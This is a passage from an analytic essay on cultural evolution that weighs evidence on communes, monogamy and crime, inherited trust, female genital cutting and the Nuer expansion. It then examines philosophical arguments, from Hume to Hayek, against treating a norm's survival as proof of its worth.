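Communes are useful for studying norms because each has a known membership and a written purpose, and most eventually dissolve. Members live off one another's work, so each is tempted to work less. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rituals and taboos help to solve this problem. Someone who only wants to live off others' work is unlikely to give up meat, tobacco and private property, so the people who accept such rules are mostly those who will work.

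Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They used historical records to count the constraints and rituals each commune required, and compared that number with how long the commune lasted. Religious communes had more than twice as many requirements as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number made no clear difference. Once Sosis and Bressler accounted for the number of requirements, being religious no longer predicted that a commune would last longer.

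A study of 143 communes found that 63% of religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of secular ones. One explanation is that members of secular communes expect a better life on earth and can see when they aren't getting it, while members of religious communes expect much of their reward after death.

The number of requirements may partly reflect a commune's age. A commune that lasted fifty years had more time to add rules, and to leave records of them, than one that collapsed in its second year. Harsh rules may also be a sign that members were already committed, since a leader can ban coffee and private property only if the members are willing to stay.

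Later evidence has made the role of religion less certain. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, examined which of 454 modern American communes survived from 1995 to 2000. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival once they controlled for other features. Communes were more likely to survive if they were larger, were older or owned their land. Joining fees and income sharing, the closest things in the data to costly rules, were not among the factors that mattered.

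This weakens the case for religion more than the case for strict religious rules. The sample came from a voluntary directory that left out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian sect. These are some of the most demanding communes. Religion could also work indirectly, for example if believers are more willing to give the commune their land.

A commune's lifespan measures group success, so it is a form of fitness. It can differ completely from reproductive fitness, as it did for the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy but kept communes going for well over a century. Lifespan is also a poor measure of how well a commune served its members. Bader and colleagues distinguish survival from success, since a commune might meet its goals or influence the wider society without lasting long.

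### Monogamous marriage and crime

About 85% of the societies anthropologists have recorded allow a man to have more than one wife (polygyny). Yet most rich countries now enforce monogamy, even though the wealthy men who shaped their laws had the most to gain from polygyny. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) explain this through cultural group selection. They argue that polygyny leaves poor men without wives, that unmarried men commit more crime, and that societies with less crime trade more, grow richer and outcompete their rivals.

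Their example is a society of 20 men and 20 women. The 12 highest-ranking men each marry, the top five take a second wife, the top two take a third, and the top man takes a fourth. All 20 women are then married, and eight men, or 40%, have no wife.

The best evidence in the paper concerns marriage and crime. Robert Sampson and colleagues followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70, and found that the men were 35% less likely to commit a crime while they were married. Among Nebraska prisoners, marriage cut the chance of offending by about half, while living with a girlfriend did not reduce it. Comparing each man's married years with his single years rules out one explanation, that men who marry differ in lasting ways from men who don't. But a man may marry when he is already settling down, which could account for some of the drop in crime.

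To compare whole societies, Henrich and colleagues used data on 157 countries, each scored from 0 to 3 for polygyny. Going from the lowest score to the highest increased the pool of unmarried men by between 13% and 27%. Countries with more unmarried men had more rape, murder, theft and fraud. Adding the percentage of unmarried men to the regression doubled the share of the variation in murder rates it explained, from 12% to 24%. The researchers warn against relying too much on these results because the measure of polygyny is crude and the data on inequality are incomplete.

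Chinese provinces introduced the one-child policy at different dates, which created a natural experiment. Parents who wanted sons then raised the ratio of men to women. Lena Edlund and colleagues estimated that each increase of 0.01 in this ratio raised property and violent crime by about 3%. The ratio rose from 1.053 to 1.095 between 1988 and 2004, which would increase crime by about 13% at that rate. Crime nearly doubled in those years, so most of the rise must have had other causes. The surplus of men also did not come from polygyny, which China had banned in 1953, and studies elsewhere do not consistently find more violence where there are more men.

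The claim that polygyny leaves large numbers of men unmarried has turned out to be the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that equal numbers of men and women are looking to marry. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, show that polygyny need not leave men unmarried when brides outnumber grooms. With 40 prospective grooms and 50 prospective brides, ten men can marry two women each and the other 30 men can still find wives. Brides outnumber grooms where men die younger than women, and where men in a growing population marry younger women. If births increase by 2% a year and husbands are ten years older than their wives, the wives' birth cohort is about 22% larger than the husbands'.

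Gaddy and colleagues examined 84.1 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries, comparing areas within each country. Areas with more polygyny had significantly more never-married men in their twenties in only six censuses, and significantly fewer in 34. The researchers repeated the analysis in 116,424 ways, and in all but 28, significant negative results outnumbered significant positive ones. In the American census of 1880, counties with Mormon polygyny also had fewer unmarried young men than other western counties. This is the most thorough recent test of the monogamy argument, although it measures marriage, not crime, health or income.

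The economist Jingyuan Deng, in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary* (2026), thinks the share of men with several wives understates polygyny, because it ignores how many wives each man has and because censuses can miss wives who live in separate dwellings. Deng instead used the number of married women per married man. On this measure, polygyny predicted more unmarried men between 15 and 29, but the difference almost disappeared by their forties. The ratio also rises when husbands leave an area to find work, so it can overstate polygyny.

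If Deng is right, polygyny delays marriage at the ages when men commit the most crime, which would support part of the original argument. In their *Reply to Deng* (2026), Gaddy and colleagues argue that the delay does little to explain violence. There is now strong evidence against the idea that polygyny usually leaves a large share of men permanently single, but it remains uncertain whether polygyny increases crime.

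The claims about children and income have similar gaps. In a study of 22 African countries, children in polygynous families were 24.4% more likely to die than children in monogamous families. But both kinds of family lived in societies that allowed polygyny, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the norm changed. For income, Henrich and colleagues rely partly on a model by the economist Michèle Tertilt. When Tertilt imposed monogamy on a simulated polygynous country, men could no longer spend their wealth on extra wives or profit from selling their daughters in marriage, so they saved and invested more. The model shows how monogamy could raise income, but it isn't evidence that this has happened in a real country.

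Crime and income may affect whether a group succeeds, but they aren't forms of fitness. Monogamy does worse on reproductive fitness. Women in highly polygynous countries had 6.78 children on average, compared with 4.62 in monogamous countries at similar latitudes. After allowing for child deaths, the averages are about 5.5 surviving children in the polygynous countries and 4.1 in the monogamous ones.

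Whether polygyny appears beneficial can also depend on whether researchers count surviving children per husband or per wife. Among 90 nineteenth-century Mormon households, rich men had an average of 3.2 wives and poor men had 1.4. Rich men had more surviving children in total, but only 5.5 children per wife survived to age 15, compared with 6.9 in poor households.

### Inherited trust and income

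People in rich countries tend to trust one another more. Trust might make countries rich by making it easier to trade with strangers, but people in safe and prosperous countries also have better reasons to trust. Algan and Cahuc tried to separate these two effects by measuring trust among Americans whose families had long since emigrated from the countries being studied. Growth in Italy in the 1990s can't have affected what an Italian American's grandparents believed when they emigrated.

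Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans whether most people can be trusted and where their ancestors came from. From about 11,000 respondents with ancestors from 24 countries or regions, they estimated how trust varied with origin after controlling for age, education, income, religion and other characteristics. They sorted respondents by birth date and by how many generations their families had been in America, which gave them two estimates for each origin. One was of the trust that emigrants had brought with them at least 25 years before 1935, and the other was of the trust brought at least 25 years before 2000.

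The researchers then put these estimates into an equation for income:

Y_ct = α₀ + α₁S_ct + α₂X_ct + F_c + F_t + ε_ct

Y_ct is income per head in country c and period t, S_ct is inherited trust, and X_ct covers other things that change, such as political institutions and earlier income. F_c captures whatever stays the same about a country, such as its coastline, and F_t captures whatever affects every country in a period. ε_ct is the part of income that the other terms don't explain. Because the equation includes F_c, the estimated effect of trust, α₁, depends on whether countries whose inherited trust rose also gained in income relative to others, and a country that has always been both trusting and rich doesn't raise the estimate for that reason alone.

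The researchers estimated that with Sweden's level of inherited trust, income per head in 2000 would have been 69% higher in Russia, 59% in Mexico, 17% in Italy and 6% in the United Kingdom. They treated Africa as a single country and estimated that its income would have been 546% higher. Most Americans in the African category descend from enslaved people, so their answers may reflect how the United States has treated them more than what their ancestors believed in Africa. The main result held when the researchers left Africa out.

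Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, object that most of the trust estimates for 1935 come from tiny samples. They urge caution about the measure but do not dispute the link with growth. The original survey data included only 58 respondents of Belgian ancestry and 90 of Portuguese ancestry across both periods. Yugoslav Americans were 30 percentage points more likely than Swedish Americans to trust people in the estimates for 1935, but 7 points less likely in those for 2000. The wars and dictatorships of the twentieth century may explain some of that change, but a small sample could produce much of it by chance.

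A more damaging criticism is that the dates in Algan and Cahuc's analysis don't match. To explain income in 2000, they used trust from families who could have emigrated as late as 1975, but they controlled for income from around 1930. Prosperity between those dates could have made a country's emigrants more trusting and also made the country richer in 2000. Eder (2018), in *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, re-estimated the main equation with consistent dates and found no statistically or economically significant effect of trust on income. In one of Algan and Cahuc's own checks, which used changes between 1910 and 2000 and controlled for earlier income and political institutions, the estimated effect was smaller than its margin of error.

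Trust may still make countries richer, but this study no longer provides good evidence of how much. It measures income per head, which isn't a form of fitness, since a country can grow richer while its population shrinks and other countries don't adopt its norms.

### Common sources of error

Related cultures are not independent cases. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton. Suppose ten societies share a norm and each is richer than a neighbour without it. If the norm makes no difference and each pair is an independent case, the chance that all ten would be richer is 1 in 1,024. But if all ten descend from a single people who already had both the norm and their wealth, they count as only one case, and the chance is 1 in 2.

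The comparison of marriage systems that Henrich and colleagues adapted from Tertilt has this problem.

| | Highly polygynous countries | Less polygynous African countries | Monogamous countries at similar latitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 28 | 20 | 58 |
| Children per woman | 6.78 | 5.97 | 4.62 |
| Infant mortality, 1980 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 6.9% |
| Income per head, 1985 | $975 | $1,574 | $2,798 |

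All the highly polygynous countries are in Africa except Bangladesh and Kuwait. Their infant mortality is nearly twice that of the monogamous countries, but it is only slightly higher than in African countries where polygyny is less common, and that smaller difference is not statistically significant. Much of the gap with the monogamous countries may therefore come from other things that African countries have in common, such as malaria or a history of colonial rule. The evidence linking polygyny to fertility and income is stronger, because those differences remain significant within Africa.

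Groups that fail often leave no data. Bader and colleagues searched directories, newsletters and phone listings but could not tell what had happened to 151 of the 550 communes on their original list, so they wrote to the last known addresses. Leaving such groups out can reverse a result. Suppose 100 communes pool their income and 100 don't. Five years later, 40 of the pooling communes survive, and their members rate their lives at 8 out of 10 on average. Of the others, 90 survive, with an average rating of 7. Pooling would look better in a survey of the survivors, even though most of the communes that tried it collapsed.

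Prosperity can spread a norm as well as result from it, because people copy the rich. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963, as they sought to emulate the West. A government that copies Western marriage law may well copy Western schools, railways and courts too. If the economy then grows, a researcher who looks only at marriage could credit the marriage law with growth that the schools caused.

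Norms come in bundles even without deliberate copying. Henrich and colleagues use "monogamy" to mean a package of norms that includes rules on divorce and inheritance, so their evidence can't show what limiting men to one wife would do alone. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that polygynous societies tend to have strong norms in favour of marrying. If so, those norms may lead more men to marry despite polygyny, and the census figures would understate polygyny's effect.

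A norm's payoff, meaning the measured gain or loss it brings, also depends on how many other people follow it, so even a perfectly randomised experiment can mislead. Suppose a researcher goes to a village that relies on rain and persuades one farmer in ten, chosen at random, to maintain the canal. Those farmers earn about 0.4 on average, while the others earn 3. The researcher would conclude that the canal norm lowers a farmer's earnings by 2.6, even though everyone would gain 1 if they all adopted it. To measure that gain, the researcher would have to persuade whole villages and compare them with villages that still rely on rain.

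The effects of polygyny also depend on other local conditions. *Sex ratios and gender norms* (2024) explains that where women outnumber men, most men can marry despite polygyny, and the extra demand for wives may improve women's bargaining position. Where women don't outnumber men, polygyny makes it harder for some men to marry. Henrich and colleagues also expect polygyny to help groups compete if they live by raiding and need many young men with a reason to fight. An estimate of polygyny's effects in a trading city may therefore be wrong for a society that lives by raiding.

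### Comparing whole value systems

These studies estimate the effects of one norm or a small package of norms. Adding up such estimates wouldn't rank two value systems, because norms can change one another's effects. For example, pooling income might lower satisfaction in a commune by 1 point if members can't expel anyone who refuses to work. Letting members expel one another might also lower it by 1 point if they keep their own earnings, since it would frighten people and protect very little. Together, the two norms might raise satisfaction by 2 points, even though adding their separate effects would predict a loss of 2.

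Testing every combination of norms isn't practical, because ten norms that a group can either have or lack give 1,024 possible systems. A researcher who wanted to rank two value systems would have to compare them whole, as people live under them, and the result wouldn't show which norms were responsible for any difference.

The study would need many separate groups living under each system. In the early study, 17% of secular communes and 63% of religious ones survived for ten years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 14 groups of each kind. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%, it would need about 1,560 of each kind. There may be enough communes or congregations for that, but there aren't enough civilisations. Congregations of the same church also share leaders, money and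 teachings, so 1,560 of them would provide less information than 1,560 independent groups.

The groups would have to be similar before they adopted their value systems. People who join a strict church already differ from those who leave one, so comparing the two would partly measure those existing differences. Since nobody can assign value systems at random, researchers would need an event that led similar communities to adopt different ones, such as a treaty that split a region between two states without regard to who lived there. They would have to follow every group for at least a generation, including groups that broke up and people who left. They would also have to measure effects on outsiders, because otherwise a system whose members live by plunder could rank above the others.

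The researchers would also need to choose their outcomes in advance, or they could pick whichever ones favoured the system they preferred. Suppose the followers of one system lived longer, earned more, suffered less crime and were more satisfied than the followers of the other, and outsiders fared no worse. If both groups used the satisfaction scale in the same way, and the list of outcomes included everything that both sides cared about, that system would rank higher however anyone weighted the outcomes. But if one system produced higher incomes and the other more surviving children, as in the comparison of monogamous and polygynous countries, the researchers would have to decide how much income is worth compared with children before ranking the systems.

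## Norms that spread and harm, and norms that help and shrink

Monogamous countries have higher incomes and polygynous ones have more surviving children, but these countries also differ in disease and history. A cleaner test would measure how a single norm affects both health and reproduction among women who live near one another. Female genital cutting comes closest to allowing this test, because researchers have studied both outcomes in detail.

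### Female genital cutting

Female genital mutilation includes any procedure that removes or injures a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It ranges from a prick to infibulation, in which the cutter seals most of the vaginal opening. WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025) estimates that more than 230 million living girls and women have undergone it, and lists no health benefits. Another 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026, according to UN Women's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026). Gibson's *Origins of genital mutilation/cutting* (2022) discusses evidence that genital cutting arose several times in the past 5,000 to 7,000 years, and that societies began to cut girls only after they were already cutting boys.

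*Exploring the health complications of female genital mutilation through a systematic review* (Pallitto, Ruiz-Vallejo and colleagues, 2025) combined 78 studies of about 487,000 girls and women. In surveys of mothers, about 20% of cut girls had bled excessively and 23% had trouble urinating afterwards. Compared with uncut women, cut women had 2.6 times the odds of a prolonged or obstructed labour, 1.6 times the odds of a stillbirth or of losing a newborn, 3.9 times the odds of pain during sex, and 2.9 times the odds of depression or anxiety. The review found no link with infertility.

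They rated 45% of the studies as low in quality, and some results are odd. Women with the more extensive forms of cutting had lower odds of a stillbirth or newborn death than uncut women (0.73 times as high), which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways, such as the hospital care they received. The long-term figures are therefore rough. The bleeding and injury at the time of cutting are much less doubtful, since they have no other plausible cause.

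Some girls die from genital cutting. In *Estimating excess mortality due to female genital mutilation*, Ghosh, Flowe and Rockey (2023) examined whether girls in 15 countries died at higher rates at the ages when cutting usually happens. They allowed for boys' death rates at the same ages and for how deadly each year was in each country. Their main estimate was 44,320 extra deaths a year, but it fell to about 11,000 when they also allowed for girls' average death rate at each age. Another danger that affects girls at those ages, but not boys, could produce the same pattern.

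Janet Howard and Mhairi Gibson, anthropologists at the University of Bristol, compared the number of living children that cut and uncut women had at the age of 40. They used surveys from five West African countries (Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal), which covered 47 ethnic groups and more than 61,000 women. The university's *New study aims to understand the reasons why Female Genital Cutting persists* (2017) reports that, despite the harms of cutting, cut women had significantly more living children than uncut women in ethnic groups where cutting was common, while uncut women had significantly more where it was rare.

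Howard and Gibson think the cause is social, and that women who conform to their group's practice marry more easily or get more help from others. The benefit would then depend on how many other people follow the norm, as it did for the canal. They also stress in *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour* that a fitness benefit in this sense is not a health benefit. Charlotte Tulinius, a public health researcher quoted in IBTimes UK's *How science explains evolutionary puzzle female genital cutting*, pointed out that many mothers with surviving children have chronic pain and repeated infections.

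Later studies support the idea that marriage is part of the explanation. *Evolutionary Approaches to Population Health* (Lawson and Gibson, 2024) describes an analysis of more than 70,000 West African women in which cut women married younger, which gives them more years to have children. They were no less likely to report sex outside marriage, although many people believe that cutting keeps wives faithful. *Abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting (FGMC) is an emerging but costly parental investment* (Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues, 2023) examines the first marriages of 358 Arsi Oromo women in rural Ethiopia. Cut women again married earlier, and their parents spent less on dowries. Grooms' families paid more for a bride who had been to school, but not for one who had been cut.

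Macfarlane objects that Howard and Gibson found only correlations (*Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven*, 2017). Cut and uncut women may differ in access to maternity care or exposure to disease. The study also used one survey from each of five countries, although statisticians recommend at least 15 samples for models of this kind. The countries also differed from one another. In Mali, almost as many daughters as mothers had been cut, while in Burkina Faso the share was much lower among daughters.

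The surveys also left out women who had died in childbirth and girls who had died from the cutting. At Mali's 1990 rate of 1,100 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, a woman who gave birth six times had about a 6% chance of dying as a result. Suppose cut women who reach 40 have 5 living children on average, and uncut women who reach 40 have 4.8. That advantage disappears if cut girls are 4% less likely to live to 40 than uncut girls.

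Missing deaths can't explain the whole pattern, though. They would make cut women look better in every ethnic group, yet uncut women did better where cutting was rare. The finding for those groups is therefore more reliable. The claim that cutting raises reproductive fitness where it is common is plausible, but these data do not prove it.

### Why families continue to cut their daughters

If conforming brings a better marriage, families may be stuck with a practice that they would all be better off without. Many campaigns against female genital cutting rely on a model of this kind. A family gains b from a successful marriage and loses c by cutting, and a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. When a share p of families cut, a cutting family gets pb − c on average and a non-cutting family gets (1 − p)b. Cutting is the better choice only if p is above (b + c)/2b.

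With b = 10 and c = 4, that threshold is 70%. Each family gets 6 if all families cut and 10 if none do, but a family that stops on its own gets nothing. Campaigners who accept this model try to persuade many families to stop together and say so publicly.

The model implies that among families who intermarry, either nearly all will cut or nearly none will. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she undergoes cutting, so the researchers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school. Doctors also asked each girl whether she had been cut. One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes without a gap, and cutting families often lived next door to families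 who didn't cut.

The communities might still have contained two separate sets of families, each marrying among themselves. Efferson and colleagues therefore tested whether 2,260 adults associated cut or uncut girls with positive words. Two opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. Some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so cutting still affects marriage for part of the population. But the simple account, in which no family can safely stop until the others do, seems to be wrong for Gezira. Howard and Gibson found no sharp break between cutting and non-cutting groups in West Africa either.

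The practice is also becoming less common. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, reports that in countries with data on the trend, about a third of girls now undergo it, down from half three decades ago. According to Nature Asia (2017), Howard and Gibson predict that it will slowly disappear wherever its prevalence falls below 50%. It is also declining in some places where its prevalence is far above 50%. In Sierra Leone, 87% of women have undergone it, but *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Female Genital Cutting Among Women* reports a figure of 60% for 15-year-olds in 2014–2019, down from 76% in the three decades before.

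If cut women still have more children in such places, then cutting has higher reproductive fitness than not cutting, yet the practice is becoming less common because daughters don't follow their mothers. Ranking the norm by births would give a different result from ranking it by followers gained, even within one country, and neither ranking would include the injuries.

### Lasting customs and hidden benefits

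In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that harmful customs are common and can last a very long time. He was disputing an assumption then widespread in his field, that a custom must be useful if it has persisted. Edgerton replied that people often misunderstand what makes them ill, and that powerful members of a society can protect customs that harm everyone else. A society can also survive with harmful customs as long as it avoids disaster, which is easier if it has fertile land and weak neighbours.

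The Fore people of Papua New Guinea mourned their dead relatives by eating them, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Kuru killed more than 2,500 Fore in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them women and children. Many Fore blamed sorcerers for the deaths, so they saw no reason to change their funerals.

The usual reply is that outsiders overlook what a custom does. On Bali, water temple priests traditionally decided when farmers flooded and planted their rice fields. In the 1970s, officials urged farmers to ignore the temples and plant as often as they could. Pests and water shortages followed. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing later showed that the temple calendar had left neighbouring fields bare at the same time, which starved the pests.

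Statistics can mislead outsiders too. Lawson and Gibson describe a study of 56 Tanzanian villages in which polygyny predicted poor child health across the whole sample. But within each village, children in polygynous households did as well as their neighbours or better. Polygyny was most common in Maasai villages, which had less rain and fewer schools and services. In another study in rural Tanzania, women who married early had more surviving children, and the researchers found no consistent difference in well-being.

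Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign*, make a similar reply about genital cutting. They argue that long-term complications are infrequent, and that campaigners treat infibulation, the least common form, as typical. Many women think the procedure improves their bodies and feel closer to their group because of it. Western surgeons perform similar operations for cosmetic reasons, sometimes on girls under 18. The campaigns also do harm, for example when migrants come to distrust doctors who question them about their daughters.

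In *Violence against girls is not a thought experiment*, a critical response, AWRA Group accepts that the concerns about racial profiling and healthcare are real but objects that this debate often goes on without the survivors.

Ahmadu and colleagues are right that an average over every form of cutting is a poor guide to the effects of a prick, and their complaint about double standards has merit. But the social benefits they describe come from belonging to a group, and a group can mark belonging with something less dangerous. A four-year-old girl also can't weigh those benefits against the injury. The case of Bali is persuasive because Lansing identified the hidden function and explained how it worked. It is a good reason to investigate a custom before condemning it, but not a reason to presume that every old custom has a hidden function.

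### Norms that endanger their own holders

A custom can also help a group grow while making its eventual collapse more likely. Barrett and Armstrong (2023) describe this process in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*. Better farming feeds more people, who then need more food, so the next generation clears more land. Each farm, firm or state gains by continuing, and one that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. Barrett and Armstrong see burning fossil fuels as the same process on a global scale.

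Conformity can add to the danger by keeping people in a practice after the environment has changed, and in some models this drives the whole group to extinction.

Norms that promote growth by exhausting resources score well until shortly before the collapse. A population that grows by 2% a year for 150 years becomes more than 19 times as large. If it has exhausted its soil by then and loses 95% of its members, it ends up slightly smaller than it began. But anyone comparing growth rates during those 150 years would have ranked its norms above those of a neighbour whose population stayed level.

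Barrett and Armstrong show that harmful norms can spread, but not how often they do. They accept that culture has let people live in deserts and the Arctic, but their main point is that nothing in cultural evolution guarantees well-being.

### The Nuer expansion

Other norms succeed at the expense of outsiders. During the nineteenth century the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by driving out the Dinka. The two peoples lived in similar country, kept the same animals and fought with similar weapons, so their different norms are a likely explanation for the Nuer expansion.

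In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the Nuer expansion to marriage payments. A Nuer groom's family had to give the bride's family more cattle than a Dinka groom's family did. The Nuer therefore kept larger herds and needed more pasture in the dry season. They could also raise larger war parties, because feuding Nuer lineages would unite against outsiders.

Nuer norms were a great success if measured by land. The Dinka lost pasture, cattle and many lives, but a study that followed only the Nuer would not record these losses. It's less clear what ordinary Nuer gained. The extra land and cattle were valuable, but the norm that drove the conquest also made it harder for a young man to afford a wife.

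The Nuer also absorbed many thousands of Dinka, some of them captives, and their descendants grew up as Nuer. Nuer norms therefore gained followers partly by force. The Dinka still outnumber the Nuer in South Sudan by about two to one, so a ranking by population would put the Dinka first even though they lost the war.

### Long, satisfied lives and few children

Secular and gender-equal values are the opposite case. The Nordic countries are among the places where these values are strongest, and people there live long and rate their lives highly. They also have fewer children than the roughly 2.1 per woman needed to replace a population where nearly all children survive.

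The table gives approximate figures for 2024 from national statistics offices and the United Nations. The last column comes from the *World Happiness Report 2025*, which averages people's ratings of their own lives over three years.

| Country | Children per woman | Life expectancy | Life rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.25 | 82 | 7.7 |
| Sweden | 1.43 | 84 | 7.3 |
| South Korea | 0.75 | 84 | 6.0 |
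| Israel | 2.9 | 83 | 7.2 |
| Chad | 6.0 | 55 | 4.4 |

Finland ranks far above Chad on life expectancy and on how people rate their lives, but far below it on reproduction. At Finland's fertility rate, and without immigration, each generation would be about 60% as large as the one before, and the third generation from now would be about a fifth the size of today's. The economist Robin Hanson regards such low fertility as a grave threat to the cultures that have it.

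These correlations don't show that secular or gender-equal values cause high life satisfaction or small families. Finland is much richer than Chad and has better hospitals, more schooling and easier access to contraception. South Korea has the lowest fertility in the table but only middling life ratings, and it is much less gender-equal than Finland. Israelis live about as long as Finns, are nearly as satisfied and have more than twice as many children.

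Changes over time raise further doubts. Finnish women had about 1.87 children each in 2010, when Finland was already secular and gender-equal by world standards. Fertility has since fallen by a third without any comparable change in these values. Europeans tend to say in surveys that they want about two children, so some of the shortfall may come from late partnerships and expensive housing rather than from a preference for small families.

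These values could still spread despite low birth rates. In the terms of the earlier example, Finland's rate is about 0.6 surviving children per adult. If all those children kept their parents' values, about 0.4 converts per adult would keep the number of people holding them steady, and people from religious and traditional families have often adopted them. Norm B also depends on converts, but needs fewer per adult. Cultural fitness can outweigh low reproductive fitness for several generations, as it did when small families spread in nineteenth-century Italy, at least while there are still outsiders to persuade.

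### Health and safety

Real societies therefore show the same kind of conflict as norms A, B and C. Practices that injure people can accompany larger families or more territory, and people can live long and satisfied lives in a population that is failing to replace itself. But fitness and well-being also overlap considerably, because child deaths reduce both. Lawson and Gibson, who are wary of judging other cultures by Western standards, note that few people deny that lower child mortality and less infectious disease are progress.

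The overlap between norms that help and norms that spread is largest where death rates are highest. In Chad, about one child in ten dies before the age of five, so six births leave about 5.4 surviving children. A norm that prevented nearly all these deaths, such as handwashing or infant vaccination, would raise that number by about a tenth if births stayed the same, and would spare many parents the loss of a child. In Finland, only about two children in a thousand die that young. Saving them would matter just as much to their families, but it would barely change the country's reproductive fitness, which now depends almost entirely on how many children people choose or manage to have.

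Measures of fitness and worth can agree even about genital cutting. In the West African ethnic groups where it is rare, uncut women have more surviving children than cut women and also avoid the injuries. Where it is common, any advantage cut women have probably comes from how others treat uncut women, and it could disappear if that treatment changed.

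## The argument from a norm's survival to its worth

People often treat a norm's long survival as a point in its favour, even when they know of harmful norms that have lasted, such as genital cutting. Suppose a village has forbidden its members to sell land to outsiders for 300 years, and a farmer proposes to repeal the rule. One neighbour replies that the rule has outlasted its rivals, and that outlasting rivals is what makes a rule good. Another says that the rule would have disappeared long ago if it did no good, even if nobody remembers what good it does. A third says that the rule helps the village last, and that the things the farmer cares about, such as the chapel and the local dialect, will vanish if the village does.

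These are different arguments, and an objection that defeats one may leave another untouched. The neighbour who makes survival the definition of good reasons as follows:

1. A norm is good if and only if it survives competition with other norms.
2. The land rule has survived.
3. The land rule is therefore good.

The neighbour who treats survival as evidence can leave "good" undefined:

1. Norms that benefit the people who follow them are more likely to survive than norms that don't.
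2. The land rule has survived for 300 years.
3. It therefore probably benefits the villagers, even if nobody can see how.

The neighbour who treats survival as a means starts from what the farmer already wants:

1. The farmer wants the chapel and the dialect to exist long after the farmer's own death.
2. They will exist then only if the people or institutions that sustain them last that long.
3. Selection among people, groups and norms largely determines which of them last.
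4. The farmer should therefore favour norms that help the village last.

### Survival as the definition of good

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A historian can show that the land rule has lasted 300 years, but it follows that people ought to obey it only if a further premise connects a rule's survival with what people ought to do. The definition is that premise, so the argument depends on whether the definition is true.

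G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no definition of this kind could be true, and he called the mistake of defining "good" in such terms the naturalistic fallacy. He was arguing partly against Herbert Spencer, who had treated more evolved conduct as better. If "good" meant "has survived", asking whether a surviving norm is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Yet someone who knows that slavery lasted for thousands of years can sensibly ask whether it was good.

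Robin Hanson replies in *Neo Social Darwinism* that this objection counts no more against evolutionary views than against "any other concrete claims about where lies moral value." He is right that Moore's test applies this broadly, since one can just as sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. A known weakness of the test is that an open question doesn't prove that two things are different, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was.

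But this only puts survival on the same footing as other candidates. Someone who thinks suffering is bad can point out that nearly everyone who has been in severe pain believes it was bad. I know of no comparable appeal for someone who thinks survival makes a norm good, and who therefore has to explain why slavery was good until people abolished it.

Hanson also thinks it makes less sense to call morals independent of evolution now that we can see each culture's morals arising through cultural evolution. A reader commenting on the essay objects that this confuses how people arrive at a moral theory with the theory itself. People learned physics through cultural evolution too, and the truths of physics don't depend on it.

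Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1910 that if whatever evolves is best, people should not care what evolves. This view does not help the villagers decide whether to keep or repeal the land rule, because either choice will have been good if it lasts.

Someone choosing between norms could try to predict which one will win and take its side. Karl Popper attacked this reasoning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he found it in Marx's theory of history and described it as the doctrine that future might is right. He argued that whether to accept the morality of the future because it will prevail is itself a moral question. Even if we could reliably predict that tyranny will prevail, we would still have to decide whether to help it.

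The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, went further in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He observed that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how people came to have good and bad impulses, but it could not give them a reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley thought moral progress depended on combating the struggle for existence. Unlike Hume's and Moore's objections, his is partly about what selection favors, and norms that prevent child deaths are an exception to it.

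### Hayek on rules that nobody designed

Critics often accuse Friedrich Hayek of believing that whatever evolves is good. His theory began with the puzzle of why people dislike many of the rules that make trade possible. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, explains that Hayek thought human instincts suited life in small bands, where people shared goals and distrusted strangers. Rules about property, contract and competition suppress these instincts, and nobody adopted them after working out their effects. Hayek thought the rules spread because the groups that followed them, perhaps by accident, gained population and wealth faster than others.

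Hayek, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), turned this theory into an argument against socialism:

1. Rules of property, honesty and trade spread because the groups that followed them grew.
2. Together these rules support a network of exchange that no one could have designed.
3. The world can sustain its present population only through that network.
4. People who discard the rules for others that seem more reasonable will therefore condemn a large part of mankind to poverty and death.

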